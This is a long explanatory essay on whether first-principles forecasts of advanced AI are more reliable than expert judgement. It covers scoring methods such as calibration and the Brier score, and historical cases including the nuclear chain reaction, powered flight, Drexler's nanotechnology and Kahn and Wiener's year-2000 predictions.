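# How reliable are first-principles forecasts of advanced AI, compared with expert judgement?

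## What a first-principles forecast is and how it can be scored

A forecast of advanced AI is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do, and usually about when. People have published such claims since at least 1950 and have never agreed much, partly because they reason in different ways. Some start from general theory, such as the laws of physics, what the brain does, and how fast computing grows. Others rely on the opinions of people who build AI systems.

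First-principles forecasts and expert judgement can give opposite answers. A theorist might argue that human-level AI (AI that can do about everything a human can do intellectually, though definitions vary) is coming because the brain is a physical object and engineers can eventually match what a physical object does. Most specialists might reply that nothing in their laboratories points that way. An outsider, such as an official with a budget to allocate, can't check the theory and lacks the specialists' feel for the field, but still has to decide whom to believe. Physicists have had the same kind of disagreement. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that Enrico Fermi's first answer to Leo Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction was "Nuts!" Which side tends to be right is an empirical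 question, and answering it requires some agreement on what to count.

### Four ways to arrive at a forecast

A *first-principles forecast* relies mainly on general theory or basic quantities, rather than on a sense of the field or a fitted trend. For example, Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computing an engineer would need to replay the evolution of nervous systems within one year. They assumed 10<sup>19</sup> insects with brains the size of a fruit fly's and added a factor of ten for other animals, to get 10<sup>25</sup> neurons alive at any time. They multiplied this by a billion years and by the computing needed to simulate one neuron, and reported a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. (Their lowest inputs actually multiply out to about 10<sup>34</sup>,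 but the difference hardly matters at this level of precision.) The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10<sup>16</sup>. They concluded that even a century of Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth of computer performance, would not close the gap unless engineers could search far more efficiently than evolution did. They could not say whether a more efficient search would reduce the computing needed by 5 orders of magnitude or by 25.

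*Trend extrapolation* means continuing a measured series at its past rate. One such series is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and perhaps faster towards the end. A one-hour horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in a little over four years if it doubled every seven months, or in about two and a half years if it doubled every four. Forecasters also extrapolate training computation and *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. They also use *scaling laws*, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training computation. Extrapolation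 assumes that the process will continue as before, so a breakthrough or a plateau would make the forecast wrong.

A third method starts from a *base rate*, which is how often claims of a given kind have proved true or events of a given kind have happened. The past cases used to calculate the rate are the *reference class*. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes how the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this method in 1965. He saw a near-universal pattern in AI of early success, lofty claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and predicted that the optimism of his own day would fade too. The method's weakness is that the forecaster has to choose the class. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, illustrate this with an example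 from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, and each class has its own rate. They think no class is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI to be useful.

*Expert judgement* is the stated opinion or probability of people who work in the relevant field. The earliest such survey that Muehlhauser (2016) found when studying old AI forecasts dates from 1972. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists, who seem not to have been asked how sure they were. Of these, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later.

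Purely first-principles forecasts are rare. Armstrong and colleagues describe an expert who says that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain power, and who then reads the date off Moore's law. That forecast depends on the expert's opinion that this much power will be enough. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate also combines neuron counts from biology, a trend (Moore's law) and a guess at the discount for clever search. So the label "first-principles" describes what a forecast mostly relies on, and a sceptic should look for the judgement that fills the gaps.

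### Whether, when and how

People who argue about a future technology often fail to distinguish three kinds of claim that need different evidence. A *possibility claim* is that engineers can build the technology, a *timing claim* is that it will exist by a certain date, and a *route claim* is that they will build it in a certain way.

The human brain is about as good a proof as one could ask for that general intelligence is possible. If brains work mechanically, then some arrangement of matter has general intelligence, and the remaining question is whether people can make another. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects had long shown that a body heavier than air can stay up. But we can't infer a date from the brain's existence. Shulman and Bostrom quote a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers: evolution produced human intelligence;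 if evolution can do that, then we can probably produce human-level AI "(before long)"; so we probably will, before long. The timing claim rests entirely on the words in brackets. To support them, one needs a further premise, that engineers will not find the problem extremely difficult, and the evidence for it has to come from somewhere other than evolution. Evolution's success means that running an evolutionary process is one way to get intelligence, but it may not be the only way or the easiest.

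There is a subtler problem with inferring from the human brain that intelligence is easy to produce. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it arises on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still see that intelligence had evolved there, just as they would if it were common. This is an extreme case of a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because some cases, usually the striking ones, are more likely than others to be recorded. Here, the planets where intelligence never evolved have nobody to record the failure. Shulman and Bostrom think the objection can be wholly or partly answered, depending on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. The objection bears on how hard it is to build advanced AI, and therefore on when it might arrive, but not on whether it is possible, since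 one success is enough to show that.

Yudkowsky and Soares are firmly on the theorist's side, but they concede in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, another supplement to their book, that even the first person to see that a technology is possible cannot tell when it will arrive. Armstrong and colleagues would make an exception for goals that need only what they call grind, meaning hard work and resources applied to a known problem, because people can predict the dates of those fairly well. People mostly can't do this when a goal needs insight. For example, nobody knows how to forecast the year in which a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since the nineteenth century. A good part of the dispute over AI dates is therefore about how much insight is still missing.

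### Scoring a forecast

No single outcome can prove a 70% forecast right or wrong. With many forecasts, we can check *calibration*, which is how well the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, one in ten of the events to which a forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen. We learn little from a count of correct predictions unless we also know how confident the forecaster was. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the example of someone whose predictions come true half the time. She did fine if she held them with 50% confidence, but was badly overconfident if she held them with 90% confidence.

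Calibration is not yet skill. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for weather forecasts that rewards both. In the form now usual, the *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *x*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

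$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Someone who gives 10% to an event that then happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Someone who said 50% scores 0.25, and would have scored 0.25 had the event not happened, while the 10% forecaster would then have had 0.01. (Brier himself added up the errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his figures are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

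Because the score squares each error, a forecaster can expect her best score by reporting what she believes. If she believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*, her expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on her report, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. Brier wrote that a forecaster who reports only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". But the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. A forecaster who believes 10% and reports 0% expects to score 0.10 instead of 0.09, and it takes a long series of forecasts to distinguish such a gap from luck.

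A score also needs a baseline for comparison. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions and the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored a worse 0.42, so the forecaster knew more than the overall frequency of rain. Muehlhauser notes that old long-range forecasts rarely have such a baseline. Without one, we can't tell whether a forecaster answered hard questions well or was asked easy ones.

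Past AI forecasts were mostly made in words, and some are too vague to score. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In the same talk he said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Anyone could check the chess forecast in 1967, but the broader one can't be scored because "a visible future" sets no deadline. "Soon" has the same problem. Events can refute a forecast of "never", but no finite wait can confirm it. Muehlhauser quotes John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, as saying in 1977 that the breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years". That was an honest statement of ignorance, perhaps even a wise one, but almost no outcome could count against it.

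A good record on everyday questions is almost no evidence that a forecaster can tell a one-in-a-hundred event from a one-in-a-million event. This applies even to *superforecasters*, generalists selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score. A good record is much better evidence where the probabilities are middling, as they are for many questions about what AI will do within a few years.

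### Four cells, and the one that people remember

To find out whether theory is a good guide, one would sort past cases by the forecast and by the outcome.

| | The capability came | It did not come |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast from theory: it will come** | The nuclear chain reaction | I. J. Good's machines that take over the hardest problems of science, which he expected by 1978 |
| **Forecast from theory: it will not come, or not for ages** | Powered flight, two months after a newspaper put it a million years off | Perpetual motion, which the conservation of energy rules out |

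Two of these entries reasoned from evolution and erred in opposite directions. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good noted that only a million of the billions of years of evolution behind a human baby were spent in human form. He inferred that building the mind of a small lizard was the hard part and that the rest would follow easily. In 1903 the *New York Times* used the time birds need to evolve wings to estimate that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years.

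Stories about theorists whom the experts laughed at nearly all come from the top left cell, where theory predicted a capability and it came, because outsiders who were wrong don't make good stories. To judge an outsider's forecast, we need to know what share of the top row is in that cell. Suppose people remember eight vindicated theorists. If eight others made equally good arguments and were wrong, theory was right half the time. If 792 others did, it was right one time in a hundred, but people would remember the same eight stories. The bottom row matters too, because if capabilities came just as often when theory predicted they wouldn't, a "yes" from theory carries no information.

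It is just as easy to select examples that support the opposite conclusion. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) acknowledges that experts wrongly called flight and spaceflight impossible, then lists optimistic forecasts that failed, including self-driving cars in 1958 and again in 2016. Muehlhauser found that most of the debate on long-range forecasting consists of each side listing the examples that suit it.

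Even in a complete table, the right-hand column would be unreliable, because a forecast that something will happen can't be proved wrong if it has no date. Its case can move to the left-hand column if the event happens, but it can't move back. Only forecasts that say when something will happen can be properly placed in the table.

### What to expect of experts and of theorists

There are decent reasons to expect experts to do well, since they know which approaches people have tried and why those failed. Armstrong and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot easily acquire this knowledge and should not dismiss it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, adds that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular over long periods, which gives experts trends to use, and that an average of many opinions tends to beat a randomly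 chosen one. The same discussion also mentions a long study of political forecasts in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Expertise seems to help mainly with repetitive tasks that can be broken into smaller problems and give quick feedback, whereas forecasting human-level AI is a one-off task with hardly any feedback.

Experts have even less basis for saying that something is impossible. They know that the approaches found so far are blocked, but their claim also covers approaches that nobody has thought of. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, itself a very sceptical work, illustrates this with a walker who has met a boulder on every forest path for decades and still cannot rule out a clear path.

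The case for forecasting from theory is that some outcomes are easy to predict even when their details are impossible to predict. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's example of an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can say where each molecule will be in ten minutes, but everybody knows that the cube will melt. When a theory is that good, a specialist's hunch to the contrary should carry no weight. But thermodynamics had passed many tests before anyone relied on it this way, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI has no theory as well tested. They contrast AI with asteroid impacts, where physics and thousands of observed small impacts together yield a usable probability for a large one. Estimates of the computing power that human-level AI needs rest on far shakier assumptions about what the brain computes and whether a machine must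 compute as much. The theorist and the specialists disagree about whether the outcome of advanced AI is as easy to predict as the melting of the ice cube.

Credentials don't settle which forecaster to trust either. Armstrong and colleagues write that, by every reasonable test available at the time, the founders of AI who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 should have forecast their field better than Dreyfus, an outsider with no background in it, but Dreyfus forecast it better. This is only one pair of forecasts, chosen because it is famous. Someone outside the field who is deciding whom to trust needs a large and varied collection of forecasts, with dates and probabilities, scored against a baseline after ten years or more. Muehlhauser looked for such a collection and had not found one by 2019. The closest he could name was Tetlock's work on politics and economics, in which most of the scored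 questions ran for five years or less.

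## Nuclear energy, flight and nanotechnology: theory against expert opinion

There is no large scored collection of forecasts, so debates about whether to trust theorists or specialists have relied mostly on famous cases, most often nuclear energy. In the popular versions of that story, an eminent physicist dismissed the idea as "moonshine", an unemployed physicist saw that it could work, and the atomic bomb followed twelve years later. These versions leave out most of what physicists did not know at the time, which readers need to know to judge the forecasts.

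### From moonshine to fission, 1933 to 1938

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, opened a discussion on splitting atoms at the British Association's meeting in Leicester. According to the journal *Nature*, he warned people who hoped to get power from changing one element into another that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". A later biography reports that he also said physicists would probably never control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. The Otago Daily Times in New Zealand reported his dismissal of atomic power two days after the meeting, in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933).

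Rutherford had a good reason for dismissing atomic power. Physicists at the time split nuclei by firing protons at them. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so hardly any protons hit, and the apparatus consumed vastly more energy than the few successful collisions released. Atomic power was indeed impractical by that method, but "never" also covered methods that nobody had thought of. Rutherford had opened a similar discussion in the same city in 1907, and *Atomic Transmutation*, the report in *Nature*, remarked that physics had changed almost beyond recognition since then. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he understood the energy in the nucleus better than anyone and feared its release.

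Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that it set him thinking as he walked, and that the idea of a chain reaction came to him while he crossed Southampton Row. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, carry no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element split when it absorbed one neutron and emitted two, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. Szilard did not know which element might do this or how to look for it.

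Szilard's first candidate for a chain reaction was beryllium. According to the published atomic masses, a beryllium nucleus was heavy enough to break into lighter pieces and a neutron, and Szilard thought that a passing neutron might trigger this. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. Hargittai, in *Leo Szilard*, mentions iodine as another candidate. In a patent application of March 1934, Szilard also gave uranium and thorium as examples of unstable elements because they emit alpha particles. Uranium can sustain a chain reaction, but for a different reason. Other parts of the application relied on clumps of two or four neutrons, which nobody had shown to exist.

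Szilard wanted to pay somebody to test all 92 elements. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the £2,000 for this and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though perhaps he would in Russia. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, and that the mechanisms Szilard was then considering were in fact unworkable.

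By 1938 Szilard had come to roughly share their view. Indium's odd radioactivity had made him hope that neutrons split it, but two weeks of work in Rochester, New York, showed that they don't. On 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty, to which he had assigned the patent to keep it secret, asking to withdraw it because he could not make the process work. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin who were not looking for a chain reaction, found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January 1939 and cabled the Admiralty on the 26th to cancel his letter.

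The date of fission's discovery depended a good deal on luck. Fermi had bombarded uranium with neutrons years earlier, but according to the Nuclear Museum, he covered his samples with a thin sheet to block alpha particles, and the sheet also stopped the fragments of the split nuclei. If he had forgotten the sheet even once, physicists would have known about fission years sooner. A forecaster could not have used nuclear theory to predict whether he would forget it.

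### One number, and what theory could say about it

Whether a chain reaction keeps going depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *N*<sub>0</sub> nuclei split at the start, the number that split *n* generations later is

$$N_n = N_0\,k^n$$

With *k* = 2, a single fission leads to about a thousand after ten generations and a million after twenty, as the physicist Edward Teller explains in an interview for Web of Stories. The eightieth generation has about 10<sup>24</sup> fissions, bringing the total to about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. That is nearly every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. (Teller says that fifty generations would use up most of a chunk of uranium, but that is too few, since 2<sup>50</sup> nuclei weigh less than a microgram.)

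When *k* is close to 1, small differences in it determine whether the reaction grows or dies out. Over a thousand generations, *k* = 1.01 multiplies the reaction about 21,000 times, while *k* = 0.99 cuts it to one part in 23,000. So the question was whether engineers could arrange some material so that *k* exceeded 1. By 1934 Szilard had identified this condition and the need for a minimum size, because too many neutrons escape from a small lump. He could work out from theory what to look for and how much energy it would release, but not whether any such material existed in nature.

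After Hahn published, physicists could predict a little more from theory. Heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than medium-weight ones. A uranium-235 nucleus that has just absorbed a neutron has 92 protons and 144 neutrons. The heaviest stable forms of barium and krypton have 82 and 50 neutrons, so a split into those two elements leaves 12 too many. Szilard saw at once that the fragments must emit some of them. But a fragment can also get rid of surplus neutrons by turning them into protons, which releases no neutrons to split other nuclei. The theory of 1939 did not determine how many of the 12 would escape as free neutrons. We now know the average is about two and a half.

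The natural supply of uranium was another piece of luck. Only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which decays faster than the rest. In two billion years the share will be about 0.14%, too little for a reactor like the first one, which used natural uranium and graphite.

### Fermi's ten percent

In Szilard's account, Enrico Fermi thought of the chain reaction independently and talked about it at a meeting in Washington in late January 1939. Szilard, who was ill, asked Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that physicists should keep such ideas secret, because fission would very likely release neutrons, which might make bombs possible. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why, he said there was a remote possibility that uranium emitted neutrons when it split, in which case one could of course make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi objected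 that ten percent was not remote if they might die of it.

Fermi's ten percent referred to the release of neutrons in fission, not to Szilard's 1933 idea or the chance that someone would build a bomb. He gave the figure after the Washington meeting and shortly before Szilard's letter of 2 February 1939, before anyone had detected these neutrons. According to Weart, Fermi was doubtful because a splitting nucleus seemed unlikely to release enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. The figure comes from Szilard's memory, which he recorded on tape about twenty years later.

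Retellings blur this history. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares move from the street crossing of 1933 to Fermi's reply without giving a new date, and do not mention the neutrons. They ask what physical argument could have justified Fermi's "Nuts!", and suspect that the idea merely felt crazy to him. They also warn against inventing clever reasons for him in hindsight, since one can always find plausible arguments against something true. The warning is sensible, but the neutron count was Fermi's actual reason, and he soon began measuring it.

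They also write that Fermi lost the argument over secrecy. He agreed to hold back his results, but only until a French team under Frédéric Joliot published the same finding in March 1939. The head of Fermi's department then decided to publish, and the American papers came out in April. According to Weart, secrecy was not reasonably complete until more than a year later.

Szilard got his answer on 3 March 1939, about five weeks after the conversation. He had borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium and sent to England for a block of beryllium, which gives off slow neutrons when radium's gamma rays strike it. He and Walter Zinn aimed these at uranium and in one afternoon saw fast neutrons coming out, which had to be new because the ones going in were slow. The groups at Columbia University estimated about two neutrons per fission. Weart says this made a chain reaction look only barely possible,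 since some neutrons are always lost without causing another fission.

Getting *k* above 1 took almost four more years. That summer Fermi, Szilard and their colleague Herbert Anderson thought that a mixture of uranium and water would work, until a visitor, George Placzek, pointed out that they had misjudged how many neutrons it would absorb. Szilard turned to graphite. To calculate *k*, the physicists had to multiply three quantities, each known to within about 20%, so the product had an error of about 35%. The best attainable value was about 1.1, so they couldn't decide from the calculation whether to go on. They built a large stack of graphite and uranium oxide and measured *k* for the stack as a whole, which came to 0.87. They took out the iron cans, bought purer materials and built larger piles, and on 2 December 1942 Fermi's reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction, with *k* only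 just above 1. The Nuclear Museum lists Szilard among those who helped to build it.

The experts also had doubts about the atomic bomb. In 1939 Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, and the French team thought a bomb unlikely for many years, if ever. Weart judges that the French were entirely right about the weapon they had in mind, a mass of natural uranium weighing tons. They had not seriously considered separating out the rare uranium-235, and nobody had yet discovered plutonium. The bombs of 1945 used those two materials. The French were right about the route they had considered, but an official who took them to mean that no atomic bomb was possible would have been badly misled.

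Fermi was an expert on neutrons and one of the best theorists alive, and he had followed the same chain of reasoning as Szilard, so the episode also doesn't quite fit the description "theory against expert opinion". They differed over one unmeasured number and over what to do before anyone measured it. Szilard wrote that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it. Szilard was right about the number. His case for precautions would have been good even if the neutrons had never appeared, because a ten percent chance is a lot when the outcome is an atomic bomb in Hitler's hands. Even Szilard hedged about what would follow. Just after he heard of fission, he wrote that it might lead "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs", according to a history by OSTI, the US Department of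 Energy's office for scientific information.

### Powered flight

Prominent experts also doubted that heavier-than-air flight was possible. In 1888 the geologist Joseph Le Conte argued that flying animals never weigh much more than fifty pounds and that machinery could hardly improve on muscle and bone, so a flying machine heavy enough to carry a man was impossible. Lord Kelvin, the most famous physicist in Britain, wrote in 1896 that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. In 1901 George Melville, the US Navy's chief engineer, called confident predictions of success close to absurd.

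The astronomer Simon Newcomb had a more mathematical argument. Doubling every length in a flying machine gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight. Large machines should therefore fail where small ones succeed, and Newcomb suggested in 1901 that the first successful flying machine would carry nothing heavier than an insect. The scaling rule is correct, but lift also grows with the square of the speed, so a machine four times as long can stay up by flying twice as fast. Newcomb knew that speed provides lift, but objected that such a fast machine could never stop safely.

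These men were eminent, but they did not build flying machines. People who did, such as Otto Lilienthal in Germany and Samuel Langley in the United States, mostly thought that flight was possible. Le Conte and Newcomb, by contrast, reasoned from general principles. This famous failure of expert opinion was therefore in large part a failure of theory, or at least of theory by people who had not tried to build a flying machine themselves.

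The best-known pessimist about flight, Wilbur Wright, did build flying machines. He told the Aéro-Club de France in 1908 that in 1901 he had said to his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird (2020) suggests that Wright may have made a real forecast and got it wrong, invented the story to make the achievement sound grander, exaggerated it in memory over seven years, or spoken in frustration without meaning to make a forecast. Frustration is plausible, since the brothers' 1901 glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested some 200 wing shapes and replaced the published figures with their own. As with the neutrons, the pessimistic forecast came before the key measurement had been made.

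### Drexler's molecular factories

Any generalisation from Szilard should also account for K. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described machines that would manufacture almost anything by placing reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. He worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992), which is among the most thorough first-principles analyses of a technology that did not exist.

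Cells already contain machines of roughly this kind. A ribosome joins amino acids in the order that a genetic message specifies, up to about twenty a second in bacteria. Ribosomes show that molecular machinery can build complicated products, much as birds showed that heavy bodies can fly. Drexler still had to show that artificial machines could build a wider range of products from harder materials.

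One obvious worry is heat, which makes every part of a tiny machine tremble. Suppose that a molecular arm resists being pushed aside like a spring of stiffness *s*. Statistical mechanics gives the typical distance σ by which its tip strays at temperature *T*:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k_B T}{s}}$$

Here *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. That is accurate enough to control where a bond forms. An arm a hundred times floppier would stray by 0.2 nanometres and could easily hit the wrong atom, so Drexler wanted stiff, diamond-like parts instead of soft ones like proteins. He made similar estimates for friction, error rates and speed, and concluded that a desktop factory could make a kilogram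 of products within hours.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought this was impossible. He made two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. A chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms at once, so a machine would need many "fingers" to control them, and fingers made of atoms are too fat to fit into the space. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to one may not detach.

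Drexler and Smalley debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler said that he had never proposed fingers, and that ribosomes and enzymes work without them. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which rules out most of the materials Drexler wanted, and asked what chemistry would replace enzymes. Drexler said that his machines would work without a solvent, by holding reactive molecules and pressing them together. Smalley didn't believe that this would usually produce the intended reaction. Neither could point to an experiment that settled the matter. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of such systems, and it recommended doing experiments.

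Laboratories have since done small parts of what Drexler described. IBM researchers had already spelled out the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms in 1989. By 2008 physicists were swapping single atoms on a surface at room temperature. In 2013 chemists made a small molecular machine that travels along a track and joins a few amino acids in order, far more slowly than a ribosome. These results count against any claim that chemists can't control individual bonds by position. But nobody has demonstrated a general-purpose molecular factory, forty years after Drexler's first book.

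Drexler's claim that his factory is possible has no date attached and is still unresolved. People who predicted early dates for it, including the young Yudkowsky, were wrong. Drexler's supporters can fairly say that government funding for nanotechnology went mainly to new materials and never to a serious attempt at the factory, so its absence is weaker evidence against him. But timing is hard to predict partly because it depends on research funding, which a theory of molecular machines doesn't forecast.

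After December 1938, Szilard's idea depended mostly on one number, and a borrowed gram of radium was enough to get a first estimate of it. Drexler's idea depends on many reactions, tools and joints all working together, and I think this difference matters more than who was the better theorist. Calculation can show that no known physical law forbids each part, but it offers much less assurance that anyone can build the finished factory starting from today's tools.

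### The lesson drawn from these cases, and the reply to it

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses Rutherford, Fermi and Wright to argue that we should be sceptical of a technology when eminent scientists confidently dismiss it, but that their record is not good enough for us to bet our lives on their being right. In his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky uses the same cases to argue that outsiders get no clear warning. Most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima, and he thinks nuclear energy probably still felt fifty years away to most people while Fermi's reactor was running.

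Yudkowsky and Soares draw a stronger lesson from Szilard, that a person can sometimes see that a technology is possible before everyone else does, and so know that the world will change drastically. This fits Szilard in 1939 much better than in 1933. In 1933 he knew that *if* a suitable element existed, a chain reaction would follow. This would have been just as true in a world without uranium, and five years later he was ready to give up on the idea.

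Aird, who was working with the research group Convergence Analysis, agrees with much of what Ord and Yudkowsky conclude but thinks their cases support it less clearly than they imply. Rutherford's speech provoked Szilard into discovering the chain reaction, but Ord's main text says only that the discovery came the next morning, which makes it sound like an astonishing coincidence. Ord mentions the provocation in a footnote, along with a historian's suggestion that Rutherford was deliberately hiding what he saw as a possible weapon. Aird points out that Fermi may have been perfectly calibrated, and that we would need many more of his forecasts to know. Aird also notes that wartime secrecy explains much of the surprise at Hiroshima, and that British, German and Soviet officials had nuclear programmes of their own.

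Aird's main complaint is that the four cases are a small sample, which Ord and Yudkowsky probably chose because they fitted the point. Someone looking for four failed dismissals could find them whether experts' dismissals were right 99% of the time or 1%, so finding four is almost no evidence of how often experts are right. He also wonders whether writers keep returning to the same murky examples because clear ones are hard to find, though he admits that he has not searched for clear ones.

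Some readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that Rutherford's provoking Szilard supports Ord's case, because technology must be unpredictable if an expert can set off a discovery by dismissing it. Both sides may be making too much of the provocation. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission, not Szilard, and Fermi then thought of the chain reaction without Szilard's help. Rutherford's "never" would probably have been proved wrong at about the same time even if Szilard had not read the newspaper that day.

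Another reader accepted that Fermi may have been calibrated but said that it hardly matters, because listeners cannot use what experts say if those who privately believe 10% say "remote" in public. Aird answered that one can ask for a number, as Rabi did. That helps only if somebody asks and the expert is willing to reply. The same reader also noted that Fermi, four years before he ran a reactor, thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, which suggests that even the best-placed expert lacked most of the information he needed. This seems right, and it applies equally to anyone who was confident that a chain reaction was possible.

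A third reply is that hand-picked cases can still be good evidence when the list they come from is short. If nuclear weapons and aircraft are two of the hundred most important technologies in history, then at least 2% of such technologies surprised nearly everyone, however the examples were chosen. That may be enough for Ord, who needs only to show that confident dismissals fail often enough to matter when the stakes are very high. The same cases also show that a technology may still be possible when an expert says it isn't.

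We can't use these cases to estimate how likely a particular theorist is to be right when the specialists disagree, because the theorists who were wrong are mostly missing from the record. We know about Szilard's work on beryllium and indium only because uranium turned out to sustain a chain reaction. If each uranium fission had released one neutron fewer, his patent would have remained an obscure document in the Admiralty's files.

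## How often claims of high-impact technology come true

Researchers can avoid picking only the memorable cases by scoring every item on a list of forecasts published in advance. Several people have done this for technology forecasts. They found hit rates from 14% to 76%, and much of the spread comes from differences in what they counted as a hit.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight technologists rate each one from 1 (a truly remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 3 meaning "not yet". About 45 of the 100 passed, with an average rating of 2 or lower. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide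 communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to the home, and their worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

We can't tell from the 45% alone whether Kahn and Wiener did well, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same 100 items (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). We do have a fair idea of how confident they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. They also gave a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have given the items on the main list probabilities above 83%. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he also considers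 a reading on which they were only somewhat overconfident. A forecaster who gave 90% to each of 100 items and got 45 right would have a Brier score of 0.45. Giving 50% every time would have earned a better score, 0.25.

Accuracy also varied widely between fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, against less than about 50% in the other fields. Albright suggests that computing hardware was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could follow the trend. Computers, lasers and communications satellites all existed by then, and the successful forecasts were mostly that they would become cheaper and more common. By contrast, nobody had yet put a human being into hibernation, even for an hour. This record is therefore encouraging for forecasts that computing will keep getting cheaper, but less so for forecasts of human-level AI,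 which are at least partly about something that nobody has yet built.

### Whether it exists and whether it came on time

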